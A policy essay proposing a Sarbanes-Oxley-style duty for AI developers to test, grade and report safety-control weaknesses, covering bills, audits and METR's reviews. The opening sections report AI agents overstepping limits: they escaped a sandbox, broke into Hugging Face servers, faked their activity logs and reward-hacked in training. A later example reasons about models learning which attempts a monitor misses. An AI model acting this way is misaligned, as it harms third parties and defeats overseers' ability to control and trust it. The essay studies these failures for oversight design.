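The two earliest entries come from a technical report OpenAI published in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In the report, OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI also found that training may have encouraged the behavior. In one training run, agents that could not use their intended tools learned to exploit their surroundings instead, and some earned rewards for it.

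Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception trigger could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined each element of that trigger in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, because the agents had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have simply used every means available, and the public did not know then whether they had tried to hide anything.

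On the next element, Arnold and Llerena argued that OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. If so, the exception for evaluations would not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says instead that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's wording favors Arnold and Llerena, because it exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

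Arnold and Llerena considered the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The agents' ability to hack without help made a future disaster more plausible, but so do most improvements in AI models. The incident caused little financial damage and no injuries, so it was far less severe than the mass casualties that the laws describe. They concluded that it was unclear whether the laws covered the incident.

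California officials were less hesitant. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that lawmakers had not intended SB 53 to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Later evidence weakens that answer a little. In late August, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation conducted with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That is much better evidence of deception than anyone outside OpenAI had in July, although it does not settle the question of catastrophic risk. It also illustrates Arnold and Llerena's earlier objection that a developer often cannot know whether an event meets these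 conditions until someone has investigated it, when the purpose of a report is to prompt that investigation.

The investigators had agreed to examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13 and not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Their findings therefore cover what the agents did far better than why nobody stopped them. Several state attorneys general have since begun their own inquiries.

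A rule about weaknesses could have applied in late May. An OpenAI team had seen agents on the internet, which the sandbox was meant to prevent. That showed a control was not working, without anyone having to decide whether the agents had been deceptive or how close the world had come to a catastrophe. The possible harm was also easy to foresee, because a model built and tested for hacking might break into someone's computer systems. OpenAI could still have argued that its staff would notice and intervene, but that argument became much weaker on June 27, when staff noticed and let the evaluation continue.

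About seven weeks passed between the team's first observations and Hugging Face's announcement. If developers had 30 days to report a weakness, a report would have been due in late June, at about the time of the alert. The report might not have prevented the breach, because a regulator could have left it unread, and the team's observations may never have reached anyone with the authority to act on them. A company that runs thousands of tests also sees many oddities, and it is easier to tell afterwards which ones mattered. The more likely benefit is that somebody at OpenAI would have had to grade the weakness and be named as the person who made that decision.

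After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also gained access to other organizations' systems without permission. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those cases either.

### Federal bills that do not wait for harm

Some members of Congress have proposed broader triggers. The July 22 version of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also lists four events, but it would require developers to report unauthorized access to model weights, or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was harmed. Its deception trigger is almost the same as the states'. An earlier federal draft also dropped the requirement of actual harm, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but it left out deception. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models that attempt to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS.

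The July text does not define loss of control. The term seems to describe the Hugging Face breach well, but Arnold and Llerena warn that it is hard to pin down and arguably does not fit this case, since the agents were still pursuing the task that OpenAI had set them. After the breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted to add language about containment, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Representative Trahan's later revision of the bill may have changed the triggers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised version as the least prescriptive of the three main proposals.

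Even these broader triggers are events, so an alert that goes to an abandoned inbox would not set off any of them. The July bill comes closer to covering this problem, because it would require outside assessors to list any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" at the very largest developers. The bill takes these terms from accounting but does not define them.

The proposed definition also uses an odd benchmark. The assessor would judge whether risk mitigation is good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore have a badly broken control and still have no material weakness. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a company cannot offset a faulty control with high profits.

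### A definition for AI

The accounting definition can be adapted as follows:

> A reportable safety weakness is a gap, or combination of gaps, in a developer's safety controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of serious harm the developer's other controls would not prevent or detect in time to stop.

Serious harm would mean death or serious injury, a break-in to someone else's computer systems, the theft of a model's weights, or a model running where its developer can neither monitor it nor shut it down. This bar is far below the 50 deaths or $1 billion in the state laws. It can be lower because a report is a much lighter burden than a fine or a ban.

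Likelihood is harder to judge than in accounting, because it depends partly on how often a model or a user will try something dangerous. Let a be the number of attempts the developer expects in a year, m the share that the faulty control misses, and c the share of those misses that every other control misses too. If the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one gets through is

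1 − (1 − mc)^a

A developer can estimate m and c by testing, and can sometimes estimate a from its logs. Where it has no data, it should assume that a model will attempt whatever tests have shown it can do. Otherwise, a developer could call any gap harmless by claiming that its model would not try to exploit it.

The probability that counts as a "reasonable possibility" should be lower for the more severe of these harms. A 5 percent chance of an intrusion that the developer can quickly reverse may be tolerable, but a 5 percent chance of mass deaths is not. In accounting, a misstatement has to be reasonably possible however large it might be. The difference is justified because a company can correct its accounts, whereas deaths can't be reversed.

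A compensating control should lower a weakness's severity grade only if the developer has tested it against the same failure and it does not depend on the part that broke. For example, two monitors that read the same log are not independent if a model can falsify the log.

Two situations should be reportable without any calculation. In the first, a model has already got past every control meant to stop it, even if it did no harm. OpenAI's team appears to have seen this in May. In the second, a developer has long known about a lesser gap without fixing it. The PCAOB's 2004 standard similarly treated a significant deficiency that a company left uncorrected after a reasonable period as a strong sign of a material weakness.

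### Three invented gaps

Suppose a developer uses coding agents on its own servers. An agent tries to turn off logging on a server, and the monitor raises an alert. The on-call engineer, who gets dozens of false alarms a week, closes it unread. The attempt fails because the agent lacks permission. On its own, this ignored alert is an ordinary deficiency, since one control failed and another worked.

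But suppose the developer then checks its records and finds that staff closed 12 of the last 30 genuine alerts unread, and that the permission system protects only half of the servers. Then m is 0.4 and c is 0.5, so one attempt in five would succeed. With five attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. A successful attempt would leave an agent running with nobody watching it, so the developer has a reportable weakness.

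The second gap is a late evaluation. A developer's framework promises a test for dangerous biological knowledge before employees start using a new model. The team finishes the test nine days after employees start using the model, and the model passes. The gap still matters because the developer spent nine days not knowing whether the model was dangerous, and the same process could let a dangerous model through next time. During those days m was 1 because the test had not been run, so protection depended entirely on the other controls. If a filter that the developer had already tested was blocking biological questions, and the previous model had scored far below the danger level, the gap is a significant deficiency that the board should hear about. If the filter was off, or the previous model was already close to the danger level, the gap is reportable.

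The third developer has a monitor that looks for attempts to copy a model's weights out of the company, and it misses 20 of 200 test cases. If no other control stops these attempts and the developer expects ten a year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, which is clearly reportable. If the network also limits how much data can leave each day, and tests show that this limit stops 99 of every 100 attempts the monitor misses, the chance falls to about 1 percent a year. The developer could then reasonably record a lesser deficiency. Adding a human reviewer who examines only the cases the monitor flags would not lower the chance of theft, because the reviewer would never see the attempts it misses.

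The last calculation probably favors the developer because it assumes that the attempts are independent. A model that has learned which attempts the monitor misses would choose those. The monitor might then catch nine-tenths of the test cases but almost none of the model's actual attempts. A developer that reports a miss rate should say whether the test cases came from someone trying to beat the monitor.

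### Too many reports and no common measure

A broad definition could give regulators more trivial reports than they can handle, and the PCAOB's experience with "more than remote" supports this objection. The number of companies is less of a worry in AI, because only a small group of developers trains frontier models, whereas Ge and McVay compared their sample with a database of about 6,200 companies. If 20 developers each reported ten weaknesses a year, the regulator would receive about four reports a week, which a small technical staff could read.

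The reports could still be useless if developers protected themselves by listing every minor fault, because the serious ones would be hard to find. The July version of the FRONTIER Act could encourage outside assessors to do the same. An assessor could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable risk mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair. Its safest course would therefore be to identify many problems. Keeping the middle grade inside the company should help, because staff can then record a doubtful case without sending it to the regulator.

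Arnold and Llerena suggest that lawmakers define reportable events broadly when only a short notice is required, and narrowly when the disclosure is more demanding. They would also let companies combine and anonymize some reports, and let agencies refine the categories as they learn which reports are useful.

The other main objection, that AI has no agreed measure of materiality, is harder to answer. Accountants judging whether an error is material often start from a rule of thumb such as 5 percent of profit. SEC staff warned in 1999 against relying on that figure alone, but it gives accountants a common starting point because every misstatement is an amount of money. AI developers have no common unit for comparing a stolen model with a small chance of a deadly outbreak.

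The proposed definition lists serious harms, so it does not need a single unit for measuring harm, but much of the disagreement would move to the probabilities. Two honest developers could put the probability of serious harm from the same gap at 2 percent and 20 percent. Managers also tend to grade weaknesses in their own controls leniently, so the errors would not cancel out. A regulator could reduce the disagreement by publishing anonymized cases each year with the grade it thought correct. This would take several years to produce a common standard, and the first reports would be hard to compare.

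A grade would also go out of date quickly. A monitor that misses a tenth of attempts may be good enough for a model that is poor at hacking but inadequate for a more skilled successor. Developers should therefore regrade their known gaps whenever they apply the same controls to a more capable model.

### Why existing law will not stretch

Some frontier developers, such as Google and Meta, are public companies and already report on their financial controls. The SEC may struggle to treat safety controls as part of the same duty, though that might seem simpler, because it tried something similar with cybersecurity and lost.

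In December 2020 SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks, disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update that thousands of its customers had installed. The SEC sued the company in 2023. It argued, among other things, that SolarWinds had broken the part of the 1977 Foreign Corrupt Practices Act that requires "internal accounting controls". That provision mentions controls over access to a company's assets. The SEC reasoned that software and networks are assets, so weak passwords and poor access rules could violate the provision.

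In *SEC v. SolarWinds Corp.* (2024), Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal district court in Manhattan dismissed this claim. He held that the phrase refers to controls over financial accounting, and that Congress had not given the SEC authority over every system a company uses to protect something valuable. He let one fraud claim continue, about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped what remained of the case in November 2025.

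Other courts do not have to follow the decision, and it did not concern Section 404. But Section 404 is, if anything, more explicitly limited to finance, because it refers to controls "for financial reporting". A faulty sandbox might fall under it if the fault threatened the accuracy of the accounts, for instance because the company had failed to record a likely legal settlement, but usually the fault would have nothing to do with the accounts. A duty to report AI safety weaknesses therefore needs its own statute, or a rule under a statute that clearly covers AI safety, with its own definition of a control.

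Judge Engelmayer also rejected a claim about how SolarWinds decided which security incidents to disclose. The company had a procedure for grading incidents, and the SEC alleged that staff had graded two of them too low. He held that such mistakes can happen without any defect in the system. An AI developer would probably make the same argument about a single ignored alert, so a regulator would need records of how staff had handled many alerts.

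## Finding weaknesses: company testing, executive sign-off and outside audit

A developer can comply with a rule that covers only known weaknesses by deliberately not looking for any. In the invented example used earlier, reporting a weakness cost the developer $46 million on average, and hiding it cost $20.1 million. A developer that never looked would lose 0.2 × 100 = $20 million on average, because it could not be penalized for concealing a weakness it did not know about. Finding the weakness therefore cost only $0.1 million more than not looking, provided the developer hid it.

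Suppose lawmakers raise the penalty for concealment from $1 million to $300 million. Hiding the weakness then costs 0.2 × (100 + 0.5 × 300) = $50 million, so a developer that knows about it will report it and lose $46 million. A developer that never looked still loses only $20 million. The heavier penalty therefore raises the cost of finding the weakness from $0.1 million to $26 million, not counting the cost of testing.

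These figures leave out the best reason to test, which is that a company can fix the faults it finds. Most developers would do some testing for that reason alone, but they have the least reason to look for faults that would be expensive to fix or would delay a release.

### A duty to test

Sarbanes-Oxley requires management to look for weaknesses in a yearly assessment of the company's controls, and SEC rules require the company to keep records that support the assessment's conclusion. A company without these records has broken the rules even if its controls are perfect. Missing records are far easier to prove than concealment, because an inspector only has to ask for the test results and need not show what anyone knew.

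The state AI laws largely let developers choose what to test and how. A minimum duty could require a developer to test every control that its risk assessment relies on, repeat the test on a fixed schedule and after any major change, and keep the results. Sometimes nobody yet knows how to test a control, as with the monitoring of written reasoning when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer would then have to list the control as untested and could not call it effective.

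Developers might do only the minimum and choose tests they expect to pass. An outside auditor with the right to add tests would make this harder.

### Testing one control

An assessment of controls has five steps: listing the serious harms, matching the controls to them, testing each control's design, testing its operation, and grading the gaps. Suppose a developer's chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, and its main safeguard is a classifier, a smaller model that reads conversations and blocks the dangerous ones.

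The list of harms should start from what the chatbot can do and who can use it. If staff start from the controls they already have, they will miss any danger that nobody has guarded against. The map then shows each way a harm could happen and the controls meant to prevent it. Here, people can reach the model through the company's website, a programming interface for business customers, a cloud company that resells the model, and tools for the developer's own staff. The classifier should cover all four routes.

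In the test of design, specialists check whether the classifier would stop the harm if it ran exactly as intended. They might write in a rare language, or split a dangerous question into ten harmless-looking ones. If the classifier reads one message at a time, it will miss the split question however reliably it runs.

In the test of operation, a tester checks that the classifier is running. The tester sends dangerous requests down each route, sees whether the classifier blocks them, and reads the log of changes to its settings. If it blocks 299 requests in a row, the tester can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of requests like those, because 0.99^299 is about 0.05. But requests sent through the website don't test the route through the cloud company, where an engineer may have left the classifier switched off. The tester therefore needs 299 requests for each of the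 four routes, or 1,196 in all, which a program could send in an afternoon.

Suppose the classifier turns out to be off on the cloud route. The grade depends on the remaining controls. If the developer has also trained the chatbot to refuse such questions, and specialists can't get it to answer them, the weakness is a significant deficiency that the board should hear about. If specialists can get it to answer, the developer has to report the weakness.

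In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Monthly tests of the classifiers' operation would have had about eleven chances to find the gap, provided they covered the affected traffic.

### What auditors found that managers had missed

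Companies publish only their material weaknesses, so finding out who detects less serious deficiencies requires the auditors' own files. For a 2011 study, Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham obtained samples from several audit firms for 2004 and 2005, the first years of Section 404. Auditors had found 72 percent of the control deficiencies, according to *Why We Need Independent Auditors*, a summary by Bentley University, where both researchers worked. Management often rated the deficiencies it found as less severe than the auditor did.

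The 72 percent may understate what managers can do. They were new to the work in those years, and they may have repaired some faults before the auditors listed them. The files also came from audit firms, whose staff had recorded who found what. Even if the true share were half as large, companies testing alone would have missed more than a third of the faults that somebody found.

The lenient grading matters just as much for a disclosure rule. A company that moves a flaw down one grade, from material weakness to significant deficiency, no longer has to tell the public about it. An auditor of an AI developer should therefore see the developer's whole list of flaws, including those it considers minor, and be able to change their grades.

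Bedard and Graham also found that many companies with clean opinions on their controls had numerous flaws. Most of these opinions were consistent with the rule, which allows an auditor to give a clean opinion when the flaws fall short of a material weakness. But in Rice and Weber's sample, auditors had agreed with companies that wrongly declared their controls effective. Auditors found most of the flaws that anyone found, but they missed or passed over many serious ones.

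Bedard and Graham's percentage does not show how many faults both management and the auditor missed. A regulator could estimate that number, but only if the two searched separately and management handed in its list of faults before seeing the auditor's. Suppose management lists 30 faults, the auditor lists 60, and 20 appear on both lists. The auditor has found two-thirds of management's faults. If it was equally good at finding the others, its 60 are two-thirds of a total of 90. The two lists contain 70 different faults, so about 20 remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will probably be too low, because both teams are likely to look in the same easy places, but it would be a start.

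### What an executive's signature adds

The Section 302 certificate covers the evaluation itself as well as its results. Executives who sign without any evaluation make a false statement, so ignorance is no longer a complete defense. Many executives protect themselves by having the managers below them sign similar statements about their own departments. At an AI developer, this chain might end with the engineer responsible for an alert, who would want to check, before signing, that somebody reads it. The statements also record who knew what. This raises s, the chance that someone can prove concealment, in the formula for the cost of silence.

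Requiring a signature would also extend California's and New York's bans on false statements to developers that keep quiet about weaknesses. If a developer's chief executive had to sign a statement that the company had listed every reportable weakness it knew of, omitting one would make the statement false.

In the United States, an officer who certifies a financial report while knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is willful. This criminal provision covers the report as a whole, so a false statement about controls alone would more likely lead to a civil case by the SEC. Convictions are also hard to win. The first chief executive tried under the provision was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Five former finance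 chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but Scrushy said that subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him of every charge in 2005.

The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (February 2026) proposes personal certification for AI companies, along with internal controls, independent audits and an oversight body. It argues that developers now report on their own models' abilities and safety with no outside verification and no personal liability for misrepresentation. The paper covers more than catastrophic risk. Much of its argument is about chatbots that seem human and the harm they do to vulnerable users, and its proposal would require companies to disclose the features that make chatbots seem human.

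What the executive has to certify matters more than the size of the penalty. No honest executive could swear that a frontier model is safe, and one who had to would probably sign something that lawyers had emptied of meaning. A statement about tests and known gaps is easier to make and easier to check:

> The company has tested each safety control that its risk assessment relies on, except those listed here as untested. This report includes every reportable safety weakness we know of.

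The chief executive and the most senior safety officer could both sign it, though some developers may have no obvious second person to sign. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against practices from other dangerous industries. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar post in detail. The scores measure what developers have published, so some may have such an officer without mentioning it.

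### Auditors inside the company

Seven of the twelve developers also scored zero on internal audit. Internal auditors check their own company's controls, and reporting to the board should protect them from the managers whose work they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work at a frontier developer. A chief audit executive would assess where the risks are greatest and propose a plan of audits, usually for the next 12 months, for the board to approve.

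Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels. The table applies them to the classifier.

| Level | What the auditors would check | How fast the findings go out of date | Suggested timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the classifier catches people who are trying to evade it | Fast, because people find new tricks | Every three to six months where the risk is highest |
| System | Whether it covers every route and staff act on its alerts | More slowly | Yearly, or more often for systems that change quickly |
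| Governance | Who can switch it off, and whether the board would hear about it | Slowest | Yearly |

A developer might be tempted to do only governance audits, because they are the cheapest and least disruptive. Gomez and colleagues warn against this, citing Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had a written list of risks and a policy for handling incidents, which might have satisfied an auditor who read only the documents, but it had not patched known vulnerabilities.

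In-house auditors know the company's systems and can examine its secrets without the information leaving the company, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may want to sell the developer other services, and it needs information the developer may be reluctant to share. Gomez and colleagues favor a combination in which an employee runs the audit function and brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material could stay with the chief audit executive. Staff who move from a safety team to the audit team should also wait before auditing controls they helped build.

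Timing audits is harder in AI than in most industries. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a major model appeared roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a developer could release three more models before the next yearly audit. They suggest unscheduled reviews after an incident or a sudden change, but even these take six to eight weeks, or about half the time between releases.

Internal auditors also depend on a board that wants to hear from them. If the founders dominate the board, reporting directly to it may achieve little. The public doesn't normally see internal auditors' findings, so the auditors can give the company a list of weaknesses but can't ensure that it discloses them.

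### What an outside audit would find

An outside auditor can check whether a developer kept its promises, or whether its controls are good enough. The yearly audits in the Illinois law and the July version of the FRONTIER Act mainly check whether promises were kept, while the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would judge whether safeguards are adequate. According to the Office of Representative Trahan, a verifier that believed a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend it. The verifier could hire specialists for parts of the work but would remain responsible for all of it.

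Neither law would settle how thorough an audit must be before readers should believe its result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At level 2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Level 4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, but neither it nor level 3 is feasible yet.

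For example, suppose the classifier is still off on the cloud route, and the developer forgot to include that route on its map. The table gives a prediction for each design, because nobody has yet carried out an audit under either law.

| Audit | Would the auditor find the gap? |
|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | Only if the developer's framework promises to cover every route and the auditor looks beyond the developer's map |
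| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The same |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Probably, with access to unredacted records at any time, but it could decide that the model's benefits outweigh the risk |
| Assurance level 1 | Perhaps not, because the auditor relies on the developer's description of its system |
| Assurance level 2 | More likely, because the auditor checks that description against other evidence |

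A regulator could combine the designs by requiring yearly audits, as Illinois does, and setting level 2 as the minimum for the most capable developers. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. An opinion on the classifier would then expire as soon as the developer offered the chatbot through a fifth route, even if the next audit was months away.

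### Who hires the auditor, and who checks the auditor

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that, under the FRONTIER Act and similar plans, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. A strict verifier could lose clients to a lenient one. In 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five verification organizations. Their certificates would help companies in court, which gives companies another reason to seek a lenient verifier.

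Accounting had the same conflict of interest. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Sarbanes-Oxley still let companies pay their auditors, but it banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, moved the choice of auditor from management to the board's audit committee, and required the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. It also gave the PCAOB power to inspect audit firms, the largest every year, and to fine or bar them. A levy on public companies and brokers funds the PCAOB, so its inspectors do not depend on any one firm. Rice and Weber's finding on non-audit fees suggests that these changes did not end the problem.

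No one inspects AI auditors yet. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official license and oversee the verifiers. It would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report each year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. A careless audit could still go undetected unless an inspector repeated part of the work, for example by sending the 1,196 test requests again.

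Anthropic has begun to pay for outside scrutiny without a law requiring it. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, September 2026) announced that staff from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better.

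A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough to withstand losing a client, but its evaluation unit may not be. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it probably has other reasons to stay on good terms with developers.

Developers can control evaluators through limits on publication as well as through payment. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence weeks earlier. They were worried about trade secrets, and one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another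 at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but it would also tie each evaluator more closely to a single developer and make it harder to notice that one company's monitor was much worse than another's.

A regulator could instead collect a fee from every frontier developer and assign the auditors itself, so that a developer could not dismiss a strict auditor or reward a lenient one. Few people have the necessary skills, though, so the regulator might have to choose between an expert who recently worked for the developer and an outsider who would need months to understand its systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, which would at first shrink the pool further.

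AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudged a developer's controls would lose its own money. This would give insurers a stronger incentive to assess the controls accurately for the harms they cover. But an insurer has little reason to worry about damage beyond the policy's limit, and it might not disclose the weaknesses it finds.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

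METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 are some of the best evidence on what outsiders can learn. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research and development. METR criticized the reasoning and the use of a staff survey, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. To reach this view, METR read a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

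Other reviews were shallower. METR (2026) evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the published summary, although METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of its August report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing.

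METR had its deepest access between August 12 and October 29, when its staff worked at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

This access exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. The company considers a doubling of the pace of progress a sign that AI may be starting to improve itself dangerously fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", though SiliconANGLE notes that it admitted to being less confident of this than before.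 In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said that the true figure could plausibly exceed two, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording was not exactly false, but it left out how close the decision had been, and readers of the public version could not have discovered this.

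According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and indicate where redactions mattered. This review drew on Anthropic's internal data, whereas Anthropic had cut nothing from the review based on its report alone. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) he also supported a call for Congress to subpoena the company.

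Anthropic also controlled the scope of the work and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on the company's goodwill. Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR acknowledged its criticism of redactions could affect its future access to companies.

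The November assessment was mainly about the speed of progress, so even this unusual access produced little evidence on whether Anthropic's safety controls worked. An exercise at OpenAI came closer to testing a developer's controls, and a duty to report weaknesses needs this kind of test. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks there and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents, as it stood on and before July 21.

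### Who decides whether a developer broke its own rules

An auditor and a developer can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what the developer's framework requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

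OpenAI defended itself by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were meant to apply only if a model could also work on its own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. They may be right, but OpenAI did not have to accept their reading. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks and criticizes companies' safety policies, points out that no independent body could settle the question before the release.

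California's SB 53, already in force, allows fines for developers that break their own frameworks. But Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A court might settle that question, but only long after millions of people had used the developer's model.

A company that is unsure how to record an unusual transaction can ask the SEC's accounting staff before it publishes its figures. An AI regulator could offer the same service. A developer that found its own framework ambiguous would have to ask for a ruling before release, and the regulator might have ten working days to answer. If the regulator published its reasoning, other developers with similar wording would know how it interprets that wording. Some releases would be late, but a developer could avoid most delays by writing its framework clearly.

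Developers might also respond by promising less. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with the law. This framework was much thinner than the company's voluntary policy and attached no binding safeguards to its levels of risk. An auditor would probably find that the company had followed it. In financial reporting, an independent board supervised by the SEC, rather than the company being audited, writes the accounting standards that auditors apply. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would move in that direction by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks.

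A duty to test would have changed the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. On OpenAI's reading, the need for a safeguard depended on whether the model had an ability that OpenAI could not reliably measure, so the lack of a test helped the company. If the rule had treated an untested ability as present, OpenAI would have had to apply the safeguard or develop a test.

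## Who is told, when and in how much detail

A developer that has tested its controls and graded the gaps still has to tell someone. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies disclose material weaknesses in public filings, mainly for investors. Investors can then sell the shares or demand a higher return for holding them, which gives managers a reason to keep their controls in order. This works only if investors react, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

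### How investors reacted

Researchers usually measure the reaction as an abnormal return, the change in a share's price beyond what the market's overall movement would predict. If the market rises 1 percent on a day when a company's shares fall 1 percent, the abnormal return is about −2 percent.

*Internal control weaknesses and information uncertainty* (Beneish, Billings and Hodder, 2008) compared 330 companies that disclosed weaknesses under Section 302, which requires no audit of controls, with 383 that disclosed them in audited Section 404 reports. The Section 302 companies had an average abnormal return of −1.8 percent, and their cost of equity (the yearly return that shareholders demand) rose by 0.68 percentage points. The Section 404 disclosures had no noticeable effect on either measure.

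A rise of 68 basis points is large if it lasts. Investors who demand a 10 percent return would pay $100 million for a company that earns them $10 million a year forever. If they demand 10.68 percent, they would pay $93.6 million, over 6 percent less. The actual price fall was much smaller, so investors may have expected the companies to repair their controls. The estimate may also be too high, since nobody can observe the cost of equity directly.

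The difference between the two groups is surprising, because an auditor's involvement should make bad news more credible. Company size explains part of it. Section 404 at first applied only to larger companies, and in the Section 302 group the larger companies had an abnormal return of −1.10 percent, compared with −4.22 percent for the smaller ones. Investors probably knew less about the smaller companies beforehand, so they learned more from each disclosure. But size can't be the whole explanation, because even the larger companies' shares fell after a Section 302 disclosure.

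Timing probably matters too. A company that found a weakness in July would normally disclose it in a quarterly report, months before it appeared again in the annual Section 404 assessment. The quarterly report could also be repeating an earlier disclosure. Almost half of the Section 302 disclosures listed by the trade publication Compliance Week had already appeared in an earlier filing.

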